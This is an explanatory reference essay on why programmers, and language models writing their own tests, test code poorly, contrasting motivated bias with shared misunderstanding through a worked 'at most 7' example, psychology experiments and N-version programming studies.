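# Motivated bias and shared misunderstanding as reasons authors test their own code badly

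## What are the two explanations for bad self-testing?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. The code's author normally tests it first, whether that author is a person or a language model that writes the code and then its tests in the same session. People have long worried that authors are poor judges of their own programs.

Glenford Myers set out the standard version of this worry in his 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*. The third edition (2011) advises programmers to avoid testing their own programs, for two largely unrelated reasons.

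One explanation is that programmers are reluctant to find their own errors. Writers proofread their own work badly partly because they "really don't want to find errors" in it, and Myers thinks programmers are the same. After weeks of building a program, they must try to break it, which Myers compares to stripping wallpaper you hung yourself. They also fear that a fault may bring trouble from colleagues, a boss or a client. Myers also suggests that people steer towards their goals without noticing, so programmers who want to show that a program works tend to pick test data that is unlikely to make it fail. Myers therefore defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors".

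The other reason is misunderstanding. A programmer who has misread the specification will write code that does the wrong thing, and will probably repeat the mistake in the tests. Even a thorough programmer who is not afraid to find bugs could miss the error this way.

This reference calls the two explanations motivated bias and shared misunderstanding. Motivated bias means that a tester with a stake in the code passing tests it less well than a disinterested tester with the same knowledge would. Shared misunderstanding means that the author misreads a requirement and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, so they agree with each other but are both wrong.

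Myers argues for both explanations from analogy and experience and offers no measurements of either. Myers says only that testing works better when someone else does it, and adds that the original programmer is more efficient at fixing a known error. Kaner (2004), in *Software Testing as a Social Science*, goes further and calls it a myth that programmers can't find their own bugs. Kaner cites Boris Beizer's estimate that programmers make about 150 errors per 100 lines of code. Delivered software has roughly 0.5 to 5 per 100 lines, so programmers, with help from compilers and other tools, must remove between 96.7% and 99.7% of their own errors. Even if these rough figures are quite inaccurate, programmers still catch most of their errors. Independent testers look for the rest, which lie in what Kaner calls programmers' blind spots. The two explanations address why programmers miss these remaining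 errors.

It matters which explanation is right because an outsider helps for a different reason in each case. An outsider has no pride invested in the code, which reduces motivated bias, but can correct a misunderstanding only by understanding the requirement better than the author does. The University of Auckland's course slides *Myers' testing principles* (2015) include a question for students about how likely an independent third party is to know what the customer wants.

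### Requirement, test and expected result

ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies testers, explains that people make errors, errors leave defects (also called faults) in the code, and a defect may cause a failure when the code runs. Some faults cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, while others do so only in particular circumstances, which makes them easier for an author to miss.

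In this reference, a requirement is what the person who asked for the code intended it to do. The written specification is only evidence of that intention. ISTQB similarly distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specified requirements, from validation, which can fail even when verification fully succeeds because it checks the system against its users' needs.

A test has two parts, an input and an expected result, which is the output listed in the test as correct for that input. Running the test compares the expected result with what the code produced. Myers insists that the tester write down the expected result beforehand, because otherwise a plausible but wrong output is likely to look right due to "the eye seeing what it wants to see".

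Testers also call the source of expected results an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of inputs, with many successes, but the oracle remained the hard part because none of that work determines what the right output is. If no formal specification exists, the answer usually has to come from a person who knows, or believes they know, what the program is for.

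### The "at most 7" example

Suppose a shop asks for a function that counts the prices in a list that are at most 7. For the list [3, 7, 12], the right answer is 2, because "at most 7" includes 7. The example adapts one from *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, in which Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) deliberately trained a small language model to read "at most n" as "strictly below n".

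Two programmers take the job and, as it happens, write the same faulty line:

`sum(1 for p in prices if p < 7)`

The comparison should be `p <= 7`. The code gives the wrong count only when the list contains a 7.

The first programmer, the misreader, believes that "at most 7" means "below 7" and writes code that does what they intended. The misreader tests it carefully, including at the boundary, and works out each expected result by hand.

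The second, the avoider, understands the request but typed the comparison in a hurry and suspects a mistake at the boundary. It is late and the code looks finished, so the avoider tests only lists without a 7. This need not be a conscious decision, since Myers describes the steering away from errors as subconscious.

| Author of the test | Prices | Right answer | Expected result in the test | Output of the code | Outcome |
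|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreader | [3, 7, 12] | 2 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| Misreader | [2, 6] | 2 | 2 | 2 | passes |
| Avoider | [3, 12] | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| Avoider | [2, 6, 9] | 2 | 2 | 2 | passes |

All the tests pass for both the avoider and the misreader, and the shop gets the same wrong program either way. The avoider's expected results are all correct, but the misreader's first test contains a false statement about what the shop wants.

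In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) run each test on both the faulty code and a corrected version. They call a test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code, as the misreader's [3, 7, 12] test does. They call a test "weak" if it passes on both versions, as both of the avoider's tests do. The avoider's tests are weak only against this particular fault, and a function that always returned 0 would fail them. When somebody eventually corrects the comparison, the avoider's tests still pass, but the misreader's test fails, making it look as if the correction broke something.

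In Barr and colleagues' terms, the misreader's oracle accepts a wrong answer (1) and would reject the right one (2).

### Three factors in catching a fault

For one test and one fault, the chance of success breaks into three parts:

P(fault caught) = P(input triggers it) × P(expected result is right, given triggering) × P(someone acts on the failure, given both)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't assume that the parts are independent. We can call the parts triggering, expected result and follow-up.

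A test triggers a fault if its input makes the code behave wrongly. It detects the fault if it then fails for the right reason. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, make both ideas measurable by comparing the faulty program with a reference solution, that is, a program they take as correct. They count a fault as triggered when the two programs give different outputs on the test's input, and as detected when the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference. The gap between the two rates is a measure of wrong expected results. (A test with a wrong expected result can still fail, and a programmer who investigates may stumble on the real fault. The formula ignores this sort of luck.)

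In the standard account, which *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) summarises, a test triggers a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, the code then puts the program into a wrong state, and that state spreads to the output. A later version adds that the test must check the part of the output that is wrong. In the price example, any non-empty list reaches the faulty comparison, so the avoider's tests run every line of the program. A coverage tool, which reports how much of the code the tests ran, would show 100%, even though only a 7 produces the wrong state.

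Motivated bias mainly affects triggering and follow-up. The avoider chooses inputs that can't cause a failure, and if one turned up anyway, would be tempted to blame the test, rerun it, or leave it until after the release. Kaner describes much the same behaviour in whole teams, again affecting both the choice of inputs and the handling of failures. When a deadline approaches and managers want to see fewer new bugs, testers rerun old tests, look less hard for new problems and hold back reports until the checkpoint has passed. Kaner offers this as professional experience, not data, and it concerns testers under pressure from managers more than authors with hurt pride.

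Shared misunderstanding mainly affects a test's expected result. The author who misread the requirement chose an input that triggers the fault and would have taken a failure seriously. The test still missed the fault because its expected result was wrong in the same way as the code.

Choosing test inputs at random can expose the avoider's bug but not the misreader's. A list of ten whole-number prices, each drawn at random from 1 to 20, has about a 40% chance of containing at least one 7 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The avoider leaves out every 7, so the triggering factor is 0. For the misreader it could easily be 0.4, but the expected-result factor is 0, so both products are 0. If a tool instead chooses the inputs at random and each programmer supplies the expected results, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of five lists contains a 7. The avoider knows the right count, so any such list produces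 a failing test. The misreader's tests would all pass, even with five thousand lists, because the expected-result factor is still 0.

Each cause mainly affects one factor but can also affect the other. A programmer who wants the code to pass can write vague expected results ("returns a number"), or write none and then judge the output reasonable. Myers's rule about writing expected results in advance is meant to prevent this. A misreading can also affect follow-up. If a customer complains that the 7 is missing from the count, the programmer may sincerely reply that the program is working as designed. Kaner describes a similar case, in which a programmer intentionally builds in a behaviour that confuses users and answers the bug report with "Don't do that." An outsider would find it hard to tell such replies from defensiveness.

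### Anchoring on the code

There is a third route to the same bad test, and it needs neither a wish nor a misread requirement.

Another programmer might understand the requirement and sincerely want to find any faults, but mistype the condition as `p < 7`. This programmer includes the list [3, 7, 12] in a test. Instead of counting by hand, they run the function, see that it returns 1, and paste 1 into the test as the expected result. The finished test is identical to the misreader's. This is anchoring on the code, which means taking a test's expected result from what the code does instead of from the requirement.

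Copying a program's actual output into a test as the expected result is sometimes the right thing to do. Michael Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, recommends it for old code that nobody fully understands. The programmer writes a test with a dummy expected result, runs it, and copies the actual output from the failure message into the test. Feathers concedes that this feels like cheating, but the test records what the system does now, so that a programmer who reorganises the code later will notice any change in behaviour. Feathers once fixed what looked like a bug and got complaints from users who had come to depend on it. A characterization test does not show that the behaviour is correct, and problems arise when someone reads it as if it did.

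Tests with expected results copied from the code can't reveal its faults unless the programmer checks the copied values. When an input triggers a fault, the code's output is wrong, so the copied result is wrong too and the expected-result factor falls to zero. Understanding the requirement doesn't help if the programmer never consults it.

Automatic test generators can be built to work the same way. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that when a developer's new test fails, the developer checks whether the code or the test is wrong, whereas generators based on language models treat the code as correct and repair or discard the failing test. If a tool keeps only tests that pass on the current code, then every test it keeps for a faulty program is either weak or fault-enforcing. The effect also appears without such a filter. Konstantinou and colleagues report that language models detected about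 14% of faults when they wrote tests after seeing faulty code, compared with 25% when they wrote them from the task description alone.

Anchoring and shared misunderstanding both make the expected result wrong, and you can't tell them apart from the test file alone. They differ in where the error came from. Hiding the code from the tester prevents anchoring, but a tester who thinks "at most 7" means "below 7" will still write the wrong expected result.

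### How reinforcement learning trains a coding model

Myers was writing about people, whose pride and supervisors give them a stake in the outcome. A language model's nearest counterpart to that stake comes from its training. In reinforcement learning on code, the model makes several attempts at the same task, a checker gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the better ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for software tasks, in which the model receives a code repository and a problem description, edits the code, and gets a reward of 1 if the final version passes an executable check and 0 if it doesn't.

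An attempt's effect on training depends on how its reward compares with the others'. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula for one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and so get advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1.

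Suppose the model makes four attempts at the price function, using `<=` in the first and third and `<` in the second and fourth. If the check includes a list with a 7 and the right count for it, the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and training moves the model towards `<=`. With the avoider's tests as the check, all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the boundary. With the misreader's tests, the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and training moves the model towards `<`, which leaves out the 7.

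## Does wanting a result make people test it less well?

Myers claims that programmers steer away from errors without noticing. Psychologists have tested similar claims, mostly by giving students card puzzles and mock lawsuits.

### How a wish could weaken a test

The best-known account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it is, from people who want a particular answer. Kunda argues that the second group still reason in the ordinary way, but search their memories for beliefs and rules that support the answer they want. A student who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, without noticing that the search was one-sided or that they also know things that suggest otherwise.

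People can't believe whatever they like, though. Kunda thinks they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. In the price example, the avoider could hardly keep trusting the code after seeing it return 1 for [3, 7, 12]. But the avoider chooses which lists to try, and a handful of passing tests without a 7 would look like decent evidence to anyone who hadn't thought about the boundary. If Kunda is right, a stake should harm testing most when the author chooses inputs, because almost any choice is easy to justify then.

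Kunda also discusses critics in the 1970s who pointed out that every experiment then offered as evidence of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People who have usually succeeded will find further success plausible, so they may reach flattering conclusions without being motivated to. Likewise, an author with good reason to think the code is right may test it lightly for that reason alone. To rule out such explanations, an experimenter has to change what people want without changing what they know.

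### Wanting a rule to be false

In the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, you see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You are asked which cards you must turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In a typical study, only about 20% of people get this right. The usual mistakes are to leave out the 7 and to turn over the 4, which can't refute the rule whatever is on its back. Wason attributed these mistakes to a general tendency to look for confirmation.

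Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave some people a reason to want the rule they were testing to be false. They had 44 Cornell students fill in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, from which each student learned whether they were high or low in "emotional lability". Some students then tested the claim that everyone low in lability in a group of monks and rabbis had died early, and others tested the same claim about everyone high in lability. Each student saw four cards, each representing one of these men, and picked two to turn over.

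Each student was randomly given either a claim that implied their own early death or one about other people. Of the 24 threatened students, 11 (46%) picked the right two cards, compared with 2 of the 20 others (10%). The threatened students did better because they more often thought to check the man who had died late.

A second experiment used stereotypes that the 80 students supplied themselves, such as "all women are bad drivers", and let them turn over as many cards as they thought necessary.

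| Stereotype | Whose group | Students | Chose the right cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Their own | 31 | 52% |
| Negative | Someone else's | 25 | 16% |
| Positive | Their own | 14 | 14% |
| Positive | Someone else's | 10 | 20% |

If people simply knew more about stereotypes of their own group and could think of exceptions more easily, they should also have done well with positive stereotypes about their group, but they didn't.

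A proud programmer is most like the students in the third row, who presumably wanted the rule to be true. Two of those 14 chose the right cards, compared with 6 of the 35 who had no personal connection to the rule (14% against 17%). This difference is no sign of harm, but with so few students and such a low success rate to begin with, a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiments therefore show that people test a claim better when they want it to be false, but not that people who want it to be true test it worse than people who don't care. They are a good argument for giving software testing to someone who would be pleased to find a bug, but a much weaker argument that pride spoils an author's tests.

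A general wish to do well doesn't have the same effect. Dawson and colleagues note that offering people money for the right answer does little to improve their performance on Wason's puzzle, and that telling them to look for violations of the rule usually helps only modestly.

The card task is also easier than testing in one respect. The card that could refute the rule is already on the table, so people only have to choose to turn it over. A programmer has to think of an input that might produce a wrong output.

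### Taking a side before reading the evidence

A series of mock lawsuits comes closer to the author's position, because the participants want their own side to win. In the lawsuits, a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision, and students playing the two sides read the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case. They guess what a judge awarded (the figure was $30,560), say what settlement would be fair, and then bargain for real money or course credit. A good guess earns a bonus, and every five minutes without a deal costs both sides $5,000 in pretend legal fees.

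The first version, from 1993, had 160 participants, all students. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and put a fair settlement $17,709 higher. These are large gaps for people who had read identical files. The pairs who disagreed most were the least likely to settle, though this is only a correlation.

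Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, therefore varied when people learned which side they were on. The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). One group learned their side first, then read the file and made their two judgements. The other group read the file and made both judgements first, then learned their side just before bargaining. Both groups bargained with the same information and the same stake, and differed only in whether they knew their side when they read the file.

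Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often than pairs who learned them later. The researchers had expected this because they thought people could more easily read evidence in a biased way than revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. A programmer who writes the tests before the code is in roughly the same position as the pairs who learned their sides later, since there is no code to defend yet.

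The effect may be small. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Bargainers who knew their side early were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, which seems generous, because their data support the direction of the original result much better than its size.

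### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

Two years after the original experiment, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to remove the bias. It used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, both students first read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then wrote down the weaknesses in theirs.

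| | Control pairs (26) | Pairs who listed weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Simply telling people about the bias had not worked. In earlier research by the same group, students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

Part of the improvement may have come from the warning's wording. It said that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect and higher than defendants expect, so students could close the gap just by adjusting their guesses in the direction it suggested.

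Later results are mixed. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 law students a version of the case with the dollar amounts raised by half, and had them act as the parties' lawyers. Among students who did not list weaknesses, the plaintiff's lawyers guessed an award $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did, a gap that was only marginally significant. The gap disappeared among students who listed weaknesses, but the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement stayed about $16,000 apart with or without the exercise. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which a similar exercise did not reduce overconfidence. That study's researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may be harder to sway.

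Programmers can easily adapt the exercise by writing down the inputs most likely to break their code before they choose any tests. In the price example, this would probably help the avoider, who already suspects the boundary and would find it awkward to write "a list with a 7" and then not try one. It would not help the misreader, who already tests the boundary but gets the expected result wrong.

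### Bias that outlasts the stake

If wanting a result causes the bias, the bias should fade once people stop wanting that result. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested this with 149 students who played interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. Each student spent 20 minutes sketching arguments for their side. Their role then ended, and they had to say how a real court had decided the case, with €5 for the right answer. They no longer had a reason to favour their side, but the prosecution's interns were still 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction. A much larger prize in a second experiment didn't remove the bias either.

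Engel and Glöckner think that once people settle on a story about what happened, they play down conflicting evidence, and so keep believing the story after their reason for adopting it has gone. On this view the students' bias came from building a case and didn't require a continuing wish to win. Programmers also spend days or weeks working out why their code should be right, so an author who no longer cares whether it passes could still be a poor judge of it.

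The bias can also appear quickly. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a Supreme Court case in class or to act as the judge. Most had 40 minutes or less with the case. More than half of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who argued against it. Reminding some students that they should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because Engel and Glöckner had found that the bias persists after people leave the role.

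*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes experiments in which a tie to an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

Timing may explain why Spamann's reminder failed. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people judged more carefully if they were told, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their views to others. Telling them afterwards had no effect. A manager who wants honest tests should therefore ask for objectivity before the programmer starts work, because asking at the testing stage may be too late.

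### What is known about programmers

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg argued that many programmers treat their code as an extension of themselves, so a bug feels like a personal flaw. Such a programmer tries to prove the program right and can overlook errors that would be obvious to anyone else. Weinberg's remedy was "egoless programming", in which programmers routinely hand their code to colleagues and expect them to find mistakes. In one of the book's stories, a programmer having a bad day gives some code to a colleague, who finds seventeen bugs in thirteen statements, and the programmer spends the rest of the day telling people about it without taking offense.

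The story supports code review, but it doesn't show that pride had hidden the bugs. The colleague took no pride in the code, but also hadn't seen it before and read the task independently. Any comparison between authors and outsiders has this problem, because they differ in both what they know and what they want. If outsiders write better tests, either of Myers's explanations could be the reason.

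We also can't infer a motive when programmers test only the easy cases, because they may just be doing what testers generally do. Most people fail Wason's puzzle when they have no stake in the letters and numbers, and software testers show a similar habit. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) found in *Analyses of Factors Related to Positive Test Bias in Software Testing* that testers favoured inputs that would confirm the program's expected behaviour, whatever their level of expertise and whether or not the program contained errors. Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) found the same preference among 42 graduate students in *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing*, and time pressure did not significantly increase it. Neither experiment varied how much the testers wanted the program to pass.

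Only an experiment that varies the stake can show that wanting the code to pass makes this habit worse. Such experiments on programmers seem to be scarce. In a fairly simple one, every participant could write a program for the same requirement, and a coin toss would then decide whose pay depends on the program being accepted. Everyone would write tests for their own program. The experimenter would compare each program with a reference solution and count how many of its faults the author's tests trigger. On average, the two groups would understand the requirement and know their own code equally well, so if the tests written by people with money at stake triggered fewer faults, the stake would be the cause.

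## How often do separate people make the same mistake about one requirement?

An outsider who tests the code has no pride in it, but has to work from the same requirement as the author and may make the same mistake about it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from engineers who hoped to make software more reliable by writing several versions of it.

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million.

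Some advocates also wanted to use pairs of programs in testing. They would run both on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the two agreed, without anyone working out the right answer. A programmer's own tests rely on much the same kind of agreement, since the expected result and the code's output are two answers to the same question.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

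Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking simulated radar points against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It produces 241 yes-or-no answers for each input.

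Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that another institute had run into when using the same task. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email, copying in everyone if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification. Each student received fifteen inputs with the correct outputs to help with debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

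The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 answers was wrong. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

If programs this reliable failed independently, two or more would rarely fail on the same input. You can calculate the chance of that from each program's failure rate, by subtracting from 1 the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, puts the expected number for these programs at 127 of the million inputs, but the actual number was 1,255.

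| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Under independence, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, and the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one (z = 100.51). A z above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs. One from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those, although the two programmers were at universities on opposite sides of the country. If the failures had been independent, we would expect the programs to have less than one failure in common.

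### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, so the methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Other programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle the points form. That angle is either 0° or 180°, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases.

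Knight and Leveson blame these two faults on a poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. So the programmers seem to have understood the stated requirements but misjudged their implications.

The experiment probably understates how often people misread a requirement in the same way. These students had a specification that an earlier project had debugged, fifteen correct examples, somebody to answer their questions, and 200 tests whose expected results they hadn't written. A student who took "at most 7" to mean "below 7" would probably have discovered the mistake from one of these. Authors who write all their own expected results get no such correction, so the experiment is better evidence about hard problems than about vague requests.

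The straight-line fault also shows that a misunderstanding can spoil the choice of inputs as well as the expected results. A programmer who forgot one of the two angles would be unlikely to test points that form that angle. If they did, they could draw the points, see that they lie on a line, and write down the right answer. Their test file would have correct expected results and a missing case, like the avoider's in the price example, even though they had no wish to avoid anything.

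Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the shared faults. Twenty-one of the students estimated the reliability of their programs, giving figures from 75% to 100%, and most programs were more reliable than their authors had guessed.

A later paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), traced the coincident failures to two sources. Sometimes programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked different but made the programs fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Both can occur without anyone misreading the specification. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which examined 20 programs from another experiment, also found that both conceptually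 related and unrelated errors can make programs fail together.

Two people can also make the same mistake and have their programs fail on different inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that had it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment for several years, as did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them quotation by quotation in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

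The critics mainly complained that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. They said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which served only to screen out programs unsuitable for the experiment. On average, the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, a much lower rate than any reported for the UCLA experiments.

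The critics also thought the task was too small to leave room for different solutions. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages for a UCLA experiment on flight control software. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA document was long because it told programmers which algorithms and data structures to use. Those instructions would make the programs more alike, and both tasks were tiny by industrial standards anyway.

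Finally, the critics said they had obtained different results. In the flight control experiment, six teams had made 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail on the same input, and they could find no sign that UCLA had tested whether the programs failed independently. A NASA project had tested this with 20 programs from four universities, and it too rejected independence. Kelly, one of the critics, was part of that project.

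Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, at least on their narrow claim. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli later concluded that, for extremely reliable software, experiments can't justify the independence assumption and subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom. AI coding agents show the same pattern. When Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 48 programs written by agents failed together on 429 inputs, against an expected 115.

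We know less about how large the overlap would be for professionals working on large systems. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with others, but that is one person. Second versions can still be useful. Knight and Leveson report that a vote among three of their programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, far less often than the average single program.

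After the six UCLA programs had been accepted, further testing and inspection found eleven more faults, two of which were identical. Identical faults made up 2% of those found before acceptance and 18% of those found after. Two faults out of eleven is very weak evidence, but it is consistent with Knight and Leveson's 1986 suggestion that debugging may remove the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, the faults that an author's own tests miss are also the ones an outsider is most likely to miss.

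### Why separate programmers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a simple model to prove that some inputs being harder than others is enough to make programmers' failures coincide, even if the programmers don't copy each other or attend the same lectures.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programmers at random and they work separately, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, we average this over all the inputs the programs will meet:

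P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs and Var means the variance. The first term, E[θ]², is the joint failure rate you would predict from the programs' average failure rate if you assumed independence. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard (ignoring inputs that never come up). So in any realistic case, joint failures are more common than they would be if the programs failed independently.

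Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and defeat 1% of programmers, while the other 10% are hard and defeat half of them.

- A random program fails on a random input with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.
- Independence predicts that two programs both fail with probability 0.059² ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35%.
- The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%.

Joint failures are about seven times as common as independence predicts, and nearly all of them happen on the hard inputs. When one program fails on an input, the chance that the other fails on it too is 43% instead of 5.9%.

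The formula describes an average over pairs of programmers, so a particular pair may do much better. Their two programs might fail on entirely separate inputs and so never fail together. But someone who hires a second programmer usually can't know in advance that they will get such a pair.

Adding more people helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a single program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A vote among five programs reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. If more than half of programmers get an input wrong, a vote makes a wrong answer more likely. When 60% get it wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

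### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programmers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the chance of a joint failure becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

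The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two programs that use different methods can fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, suppose that method B has the same failure rates as method A, but a different 10% of inputs are hard for it. On each set of hard inputs, one method fails half the time and the other fails 1% of the time. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%. This is less than a third of the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent.

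A new method helps only if it changes which inputs are hard to get right. In the price example, the person who misread the requirement wrote code that compares numbers and got the expected results by counting by hand, but both methods leave out the 7. Someone who instead asked the shop for a few worked examples might also make mistakes, but would have no particular reason to make them on lists with a 7.

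### From two programs to a program and its tests

The same reasoning applies if one person writes the code and another writes the expected results. Let θ(x) be the chance that the code is wrong on input x, and φ(x) the chance that the tester's expected result is wrong. If both are wrong in the same way, the test passes and the fault stays hidden. The chance of this on a random input is E[θφ], which is Littlewood and Miller's formula with a tester in place of the second programmer.

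Dividing by E[θ], the chance that the code is wrong, gives the chance that the tester is also wrong on an input that triggers a fault. Subtracting this from 1 gives the expected-result factor from earlier. With the numbers from the worked example, and assuming that the fault comes from a misunderstanding, it looks like this:

| Who supplies the expected result | Chance that it is right when the code is wrong |
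|---|---|
| The author, who still has the same misunderstanding | about 0% |
| An outsider who finds the same inputs hard | 57% |
| An outsider whose errors are unrelated to the author's | 94% |
| An outsider who finds different inputs hard | 98% |

The outsider in the second row has no stake in the code and has never spoken to the author. Replacing the author with this person is a big improvement, but they will still write the wrong expected result for 43% of the inputs on which the code fails. Goodwill and effort do not affect that figure, because the model does not include motives.

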